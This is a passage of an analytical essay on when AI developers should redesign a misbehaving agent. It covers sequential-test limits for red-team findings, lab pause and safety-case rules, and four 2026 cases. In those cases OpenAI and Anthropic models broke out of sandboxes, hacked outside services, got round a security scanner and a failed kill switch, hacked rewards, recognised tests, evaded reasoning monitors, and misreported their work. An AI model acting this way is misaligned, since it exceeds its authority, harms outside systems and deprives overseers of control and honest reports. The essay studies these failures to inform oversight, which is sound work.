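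Suppose the first round produces 3 findings. The score is 3 × 1.39 − 3, or about 1.16, which is between the limits, so the team patches the agent and the reviewers try again. In the second round they find 4 more, which raises the score to 3.70. This is above the upper limit, so the team sends the agent back for redesign.

Nobody has to calculate logarithms during the review, because the company can work out the limits in advance:

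| Rounds completed | Total findings that trigger redesign | Total findings that clear the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or more | 0 |
| 2 | 7 or more | 2 or fewer |
| 3 | 9 or more | 4 or fewer |
| 4 | 11 or more | 6 or fewer |
| 5 | 13 or more | 8 or fewer |

The test takes about two rounds on average, whether the design is sound or unsound. It sends back about 1 per cent of sound designs and passes about 3 per cent of unsound ones. These actual error rates are below 5 per cent because findings come in whole numbers and the score usually jumps well past a limit. A clean first round is enough to clear a design, but a team can't keep retesting an unsound design until a round comes back clean. An unsound design has about a 70 per cent chance of triggering a redesign within two rounds.

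Clearing the design only means that the findings don't justify a redesign. An agent with two findings in two rounds still has two flaws and must still meet the acceptance rule. The three-patch clause must also apply whatever the score. If one incentive caused all the agent's bad behaviour, each round would add only one failure class, and the test would clear the design after two rounds.

### What the test assumes

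The error rates, like the earlier probabilities, are accurate only if the company knows both averages. If its reviewers actually average 3 findings a round on sound designs, the company would send back about 86 per cent of those designs under the limits in the table. It needs a baseline from agents it knows to be flawed, as well as one from older systems that have held up well.

The company also has to adjust the amount it subtracts to match the reviewers' hours. An unsound design adds about 2.5 to the score in an average full round. If the team halves the reviewers' hours but still subtracts 3, an unsound design will average 2 findings and its score will fall by about 0.2 per round, moving it slowly towards a pass. For half a round, the company should subtract only 1.5.

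The test also assumes that a design produces findings at a steady rate, which may not hold once patching starts. If the patches fix the ordinary bugs first, later rounds will produce fewer findings even though the objective is as wrong as before. Factory inspectors face a similar problem when a machine that was working well develops a fault. They sometimes use a version of the test in which the score never falls below zero, so that early good results can't offset later bad ones. This version would suit an agent whose abilities grow, but if the cycle goes on long enough, it will send a sound design back for redesign by chance.

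Adaptive attackers cause more trouble because they learn from each success. Suppose their skill doubles every round, so they find 1, 2, 4 and 8 flaws in a sound design. The score stays between the limits for three rounds and reaches 8.8 in the fourth, although only the attackers have changed.

Adaptation can also make an unsound design look sound. KataGo's attackers had no reason to look for more gaps once they could win. An attacker that always stops after one finding would produce the low count that the company expects from a sound design, even if many gaps remained.

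The company could have the attackers spend part of each round attacking a reference agent it trusts. If they find twice as many flaws in it as they used to, the company can treat their improvement as extra effort, double both averages and subtract 6 for that round. But this assumes the attackers have improved equally against both agents, which is doubtful if they have been practising on only one. It would be safer to take the count from reviewers who use fixed methods, and to use adaptive attackers only for testing patches. If a fresh attack gets past a patch, the company records a failed patch under the three-patch clause.

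### OpenAI's rules on pausing and restarting

OpenAI has published several rules on pausing since July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert when monitoring detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

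This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, as a redesign rule should. But the document gives no general test for restarting an activity after such a pause. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather more evidence of alignment, without specifying how much evidence would be enough. For other work, the condition was mostly about security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many activities involving a model called Astra had to wait until OpenAI moved them to better-protected environments.

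A written rule also needs a reliable way to stop the system. On 20 September a training agent got past OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. The control works even if the researchers' own programs have no stop function.

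On 28 September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because OpenAI doesn't think developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

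The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the recommendations. Developers should track how often models recognise tests, set thresholds that block further progress, and have an alert system that can pause an affected run automatically. They should also adjust graders, the programs that score a model's work, to penalise attempts to exploit a test. This last recommendation comes closest to redesign, because changing a grader changes the reward. But the article presents it as good practice and does not describe a number or pattern of findings that would make it compulsory.

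OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates the safeguards as well as the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that before employees can use a model outside the sealed research environment, OpenAI tests whether the model gets round security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, re-examines alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

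The Preparedness Framework instead bases its thresholds on what a model can do. OpenAI won't deploy a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" capability requires safeguards during development too. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra under this framework.

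| OpenAI's rule | What triggers a pause or delay | What permits a restart or the next step | Compulsory change of objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert rule, August 2026 | A serious alert that staff can't show to be false within 30 minutes | No general test given | None described |
| Training guidelines, September 2026 | A priority alert or a blocking threshold | Structured safety documentation before a run continues | None described |
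| Stage reviews, November 2026 | Too little evidence for the safety review | A review of the model and its safeguards | None described |
| Governance framework | Remaining risk above the acceptable level | Added mitigations that reduce the risk enough | None described |
| Preparedness Framework | A High or Critical capability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | None described |

These triggers are based on dangerous capabilities, alerts, missing evidence or estimates of risk. None depends on how many patches have failed or whether the findings share a cause. OpenAI could therefore address all of them by containing a model better, without changing the model's objective.

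Two commitments leave more room for a redesign. After a safety incident, the governance framework requires OpenAI to determine the root cause and take steps towards longer-term solutions. If the objective was the cause, a longer-term solution might be to replace it, but OpenAI would decide. When OpenAI suspended training in September, a spokesperson told Axios that training would resume only once the company was confident it had additional safeguards and "alignment improvements". The statement, as Tom's Hardware quotes it, includes no definition or measure of those improvements.

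OpenAI already collects much of the information that a redesign rule would need. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September, sets out how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment findings. According to 日本時事新聞, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. OpenAI could use the same records to count failure classes and failed patches.

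### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

*All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes the policies Anthropic and Google DeepMind had at the time. For risks from models with misaligned goals, Anthropic committed to developing an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. When an alert threshold was reached, Google DeepMind would prepare a response plan for its governance bodies to review and approve. Neither policy required a change of objective, since better safeguards could satisfy both.

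*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined three developers' earlier policies. It found conditions for halting development and deployment when the developer's mitigations were insufficient. Here too, whether work can continue depends on the mitigations.

These older terms aren't a reliable guide to what either company requires now. By August 2026, Axios was describing Anthropic's pledge to pause the training of powerful models as a previous commitment. Developers also have no common standard for deciding when and how development should slow or stop, though OpenAI says it will advocate for compatible international approaches.

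### Safety cases and their critics

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It counts designing, training and fine-tuning as development, so a safety case could in principle cover the choice of objective.

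*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that most AI safety cases concentrate on the finished model, and that this literature treats a system as safe because its developer can't find problems when deploying it. Aerospace engineers base their safety arguments on the decisions they made throughout an aircraft's design to reduce the chance of harm, as well as on tests in which it didn't crash. An AI safety case that relies on finding no problems has the same weakness as an acceptance rule with no redesign rule, because a developer can always produce one by patching until it finds no more problems.

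Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system is retired. For example, a developer might change how a model is trained in response to a concern about its capabilities. They warn that a case written only to justify a finished product can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do. Bowen and colleagues read British defence standards to mean that "testing can stop" once a developer has made one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues dispute this reading, because safety engineers keep reassessing a system after release.

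Another critic, Greenblatt, thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning, and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should involve gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the objection for safety cases done well, but a developer under commercial pressure may still write the case first and look for evidence afterwards.

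MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* criticises developers for relying on lists of worrying scenarios and early warning signs. Such lists are bound to be incomplete, particularly for systems that could behave in ways nobody can anticipate. MIRI wants developers to estimate the total risk to society from an approach and halt any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. This goes further than any rule in the table, because adding a safeguard for each listed scenario wouldn't satisfy it. But the estimate would have to include dangers nobody has listed, and a developer that wanted to continue could choose a lower figure. A count of failure classes covers much less of the risk, but outsiders can check it.

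Feakins and colleagues might object to a fixed count. They criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because safety cases are supposed to change with the system and its context. A limit of seven findings in two rounds is a hard standard, and it would sometimes send back a sound design. The scheduling company could let its decision-maker overrule the limit with a safety case. The case would have to explain why the seven findings don't share a cause in the objective, and what result in the next round would show that the explanation was wrong.

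## Four cases in which developers patched, retrained or withheld a model

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly caught their models doing things nobody had authorised. Each time, the company had to decide whether to contain the model, retrain it or withhold it from users. The companies have described four of these decisions in enough detail to compare what they changed with what happened next.

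### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI designed one internal model to work alone for very long periods, and announced in the spring that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model misbehaved in ways that tests before deployment had missed. In its account of 20 July, OpenAI attributed this to the model's persistence. Earlier models gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue.

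In one evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its orders were to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly on GitHub. After about an hour, the model got past the sandbox's restrictions and posted there. In another task, it tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a security scanner blocked it, it got around the scanner and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so.

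OpenAI suspended access, then changed the model and added a monitor. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained the model to remember them better and reports that the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. The monitor follows the whole session, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues.

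Better memory is a plausible remedy for the GitHub post, where the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. It is a less plausible remedy for the scanner case, because the model's output said it was getting round the scanner, so the restriction hadn't been lost from memory. The model treated the restriction as an obstacle to its task. A monitor can catch that behaviour but doesn't remove its cause.

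To check the repairs, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to stop every program it was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. The harm was small partly because the command happened to time out.

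The replay wasn't an independent check on the repairs, and the model wouldn't necessarily attempt the same thing twice. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access, which is a better sign. But employees were using the model under close monitoring, and a rare failure might not appear in several weeks.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses that followed

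A much worse finding the same month was that OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI didn't name the other four, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the models did this to cheat on an evaluation. The incident therefore exposed faults in both the sandbox and the models' goals.

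OpenAI began with the sandbox, stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune reports that work on products continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the largest planned run on 28 August under stricter requirements.

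Most of the changes OpenAI described on 18 August were to the systems around the models. The company isolated risky work more strictly, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began using its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks. Monitoring had previously missed some training runs in which models used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

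Other changes could affect what the models aim for. OpenAI adjusted its reward models, which score behaviour during training, to discourage unsafe actions across more tasks. It also trained models to be more honest about what they had done, worked to reduce behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, and applied these methods at more stages of training. OpenAI's *Safety overview* adds that models like Astra must now pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use them. This evaluation can block a bad model but doesn't improve it.

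The best evidence that the aims had changed came with the release of GPT-6 Astra in September. Drawing on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

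The difference is large, but how much a zero rate shows depends on how many times the researchers ran the test. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the August changes, because Astra is a different model from Sol and some of its training came before the pause.

Astra may also have recognised the test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the safety card, OpenAI's published report on the model's tests, uses only three evaluations to compare how often Astra and Sol reasoned about being tested. Sol did so more often on two of them. The critic doesn't find this reassuring, because Astra may be harder to monitor whatever the reason for the difference. Apollo had already warned that Sol's awareness of tests might only have become less visible.

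OpenAI paused work again after a training agent contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes* (2026) attributes the incident to a configuration error and says the pause in training and evaluating the most capable models lasted until 1 October. By November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had also introduced a system called Control Room to track the computing jobs its models run.

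The September incident was far less harmful than the July one, and the quick alert suggests that detection, at least, had improved. But the agent still used an opening when it found one, which better reward training was supposed to discourage. The agent may have had little of the new training, so its behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the training failed, but it does show that the training was still needed after two months of work on the sandboxes.

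According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI's agents had also targeted or broken into Australia's public health insurance system, a German coding forum and two US government websites. These incidents add more failures of the same kind, but they don't show that the August repairs failed unless they happened after the repairs.

### Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra

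On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what work it had done. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* adds that OpenAI applies an especially high standard to models it releases to users. Astra wasn't the model behind the September incident.

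Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the problem as a choice between making a model more persistent and keeping it from acting without authorisation. An invented example shows how fixing laziness can lead to unauthorised actions. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task, and the user refuses permission for a necessary step one time in five. If the model always asks, it averages 0.8 points. If it never asks, it always finishes, but a grader notices half the time and deducts 0.5 points. Its average is then 0.75, so asking scores higher.

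Now suppose the developers double the reward for finishing because the model gives up too easily. Asking is then worth 1.6 and not asking is worth 1.75, so the model learns to stop asking, even though the penalty is unchanged. OpenAI hasn't said that its rewards worked like this, but the example shows how a deliberate improvement in one behaviour may cause a regression in another. In such a case, the developers would have to rebalance the rewards, because blocking particular tools would not help much.

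OpenAI planned a partial redesign rather than another set of blocks. Engadget reports that the company would look for the root cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. It would keep the base model, the network as it was before this later training, for future versions of GPT-6. This makes sense if the fault came from the later training, and it saves the expense of training a new base model.

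The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as a normal part of business and said the company didn't ship the model because it wouldn't have been good for users. Mowshowitz approved of the decision but thought the release cycle had become too fast, because less than a month had passed since GPT-6 Astra came out.

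OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later, on 17 November (Exame, 2026). Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, is quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than GPT-6 Astra, so the new model probably reversed most of that decline, if OpenAI used similar tests. The quoted findings compare it with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much it improved on the withheld model.

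GPT-6.2 Astra was also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. This resembles one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, although it may be a milder fault. So this type of failure may have survived the retraining, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The company may have judged that the remaining problem was small enough, but a summary that repeats the word "similar" from the main result should also mention the problem.

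Before the release, OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthened the containment of internal training and evaluation. It also adjusted when the new models refuse high-risk requests, after finding that the models had become easier to jailbreak. These changes don't show which part of the training restored the alignment scores. If GPT-6.2 Astra uses the withheld model's base, its scores suggest that the fault lay in the later training; otherwise, they help little in locating it.

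The new model's scores are harder to interpret than those of GPT-6 Astra because it showed more signs of recognising tests and was better in some tests at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. He is right that the same score now provides less reassurance. But he goes further than the evidence when he says it is safe to assume that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always know when they are being tested.

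### Rewinding training on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that in February the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the training had produced unwanted behavior. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats.

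Anthropic returned to a version of the model from before it learned these habits, changed the training environments (the tasks, with their tools and scoring) and resumed training. This has an advantage over training the habits away, because a model that learns to stop writing notes to a reviewer may still think about pleasing one, whereas the earlier version hadn't yet learned the habit. The method works only if developers notice the problem while they still have a clean version, and noticing early also means losing days of training rather than months.

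By spring, Anthropic was creating new training environments faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally let the scoring depend on some models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before acting, which may teach a model to hide its real reasons. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as hackable rewards and broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to pass a new review before returning to training.

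If Anthropic drew tasks evenly from all its environments, about one task in ten would have come from a flawed environment. Not every flaw rewarded cheating, but one in ten is often enough for a model to learn from the flaws. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the review missed some flawed environments altogether.

Anthropic's evidence that the cleaning mattered is a model it trained on 80 real environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The company's released models didn't misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the earlier finding that cheating in training can spread to other conduct. It doesn't measure how much harm the April review prevented, because training on 80 bad environments is much more extreme than normal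 training on a mixture that includes some bad ones.

Claude models still got into real systems without authorisation. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July and in August found a fourth, which dated from January. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises built by another company and mistakenly connected to the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic told them it paused training to give itself time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

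Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. If Claude believed this, the fault lay mainly in the setup. In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew this reading and said it had inferred too much from what Claude wrote. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Researchers replayed parts of this incident with clearer evidence that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions didn't change much until the evidence was unambiguous.

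The assessment identified two faults in Claude. One was biased reasoning, in which Claude interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had suspected that flawed training environments were partly to blame, but it found that biased reasoning didn't increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause. Recklessness could still come from rewards for finishing tasks, as it apparently did in the model trained on the 80 bad environments.

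In a simulated version of the incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to take a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks that additional alignment training may explain some of the improvement. But a model that takes such an action 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten runs, if the runs are independent. The newer models always stated that the environment was simulated before acting, and because they were right, nobody can tell whether they would have stopped in a real one.

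Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has a more basic objection to this kind of repair. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that in one error Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function. Redwood also warns that selecting against reward hacking that developers can see may push a model towards forms they are more likely to miss. Mythos 5 gives some reason to worry about this. In tests, Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to classify everything as unreal. Its live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, did catch such behaviour reliably.

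### Comparing the changes

| | Long-running model | Hugging Face incident | GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Persistent attempts to get round restrictions | Break-ins at several outside services | More deception and more unauthorised steps than GPT-6 Astra | Reward hacking, then flaws in over 10% of environments |
| Decision | Suspend access, repair, restore limited access | Pause some training, restart under stricter controls | Withhold the model, keep its base | Discard three days of training, later freeze environments |
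| Surroundings changed | Whole-session monitor, more user control | Isolation, network controls, wider monitoring | Stronger monitoring and containment before GPT-6.2 Astra | New review of every repaired environment |
| Training changed | Remembering instructions | Better reward models, honesty training | New reinforcement learning planned | Return to an earlier version, corrected environments |
| Evidence offered | Replayed failures, several weeks without a serious one | Unauthorised action down from 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0% for GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests | Released models misbehaved less than one trained on bad environments |
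| What followed | Some low-severity failures remained | Another agent reached the internet in September | GPT-6.2 Astra more often omitted known obstacles | Later assessment of other Claude models' break-ins found no single root cause |

In all four cases, the company changed or planned to change some part of training rather than relying entirely on patches. But both companies kept using reinforcement learning that rewards success at tasks. They corrected the rewards, added new ones and improved supervision. Critics and developers disagree about whether those corrections can keep up with new problems.

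### Whether the series points to a deeper fault

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so a developer should start with limited use, watch closely, stop when something goes wrong and turn the failure into a new test. This approach is known as iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it "a massive success" in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. Roon argued that if models have become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned that from deploying them gradually. GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account because internal tests found the problem and OpenAI never released the model to the public.

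Miles Brundage now regrets helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He still thinks developers should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing a model with known flaws when this only speeds up the release and doesn't help the developer learn faster. OpenAI knew before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra that the model was worse at reporting obstacles, so his objection bears directly on the third case. To answer it, the company would need to show what it expected to learn from users that its own staff couldn't have told it.

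Withholding a model from the public wouldn't have prevented the most serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, the September agent was in training, and Anthropic's models were taking part in exercises before release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, as IBTimes UK reports, that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company also says it is willing to slow down at its own expense, and Exame reports that Anthropic delayed a stage of pretraining to strengthen safety.

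The critics include people who worked on these systems. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and then resigned, says alignment is a science problem that "we don't know how" to solve. If he is right, more staff and money won't be enough. He also wants AI companies to adopt the layers of protection used in nuclear plants and busy airports. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI agreed that such practices aren't well enough established in AI safety, and that methods suited to last year's models can't prevent serious incidents now.

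Mowshowitz was blunter about GPT-6.1 Astra, writing, "This keeps happening, and it's going to keep happening." According to Infobae, Axios interviewed more than 24 people who knew about internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards, and that the most advanced ones reveal less of their reasoning. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

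The number of incidents disclosed over the summer is poor evidence for either side, because the companies also searched much harder. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and later expanded the search to 481 million. The fourth incident was discovered months after it took place, because the first scan had missed some transcripts. The larger scan found no further cases as severe as those four, which suggests that severe cases were rare in Anthropic's own records.

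Two companies with separate training systems found that their models had exceeded their authority in order to finish a task. Bad sandboxes made this possible but don't explain why the models tried it. Rewards for finishing tasks are a plausible shared cause, and Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments shows that badly designed rewards can produce such behaviour in at least one model. This supports the critics' claim that configuration errors alone don't explain the problem.

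Training by reward doesn't necessarily produce reckless models. The failure rates fell from one generation to the next at both companies, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test. If these results hold outside tests, developers may be able to correct the rewards without abandoning the method. But the gains haven't been stable. GPT-6 Astra got the best possible score, zero, for going beyond its target, and within a month OpenAI had withheld its successor, partly because the new model exceeded its authority.

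Robinson's diagnosis fits this record better than the view that each incident was routine. Developers can reduce a known failure, but Anthropic couldn't find the root cause of its worst one, and OpenAI couldn't make its model more persistent without also making it less restrained. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a limit on the most powerful systems until developers can reliably control them. Exame notes that neither company has committed to stopping.
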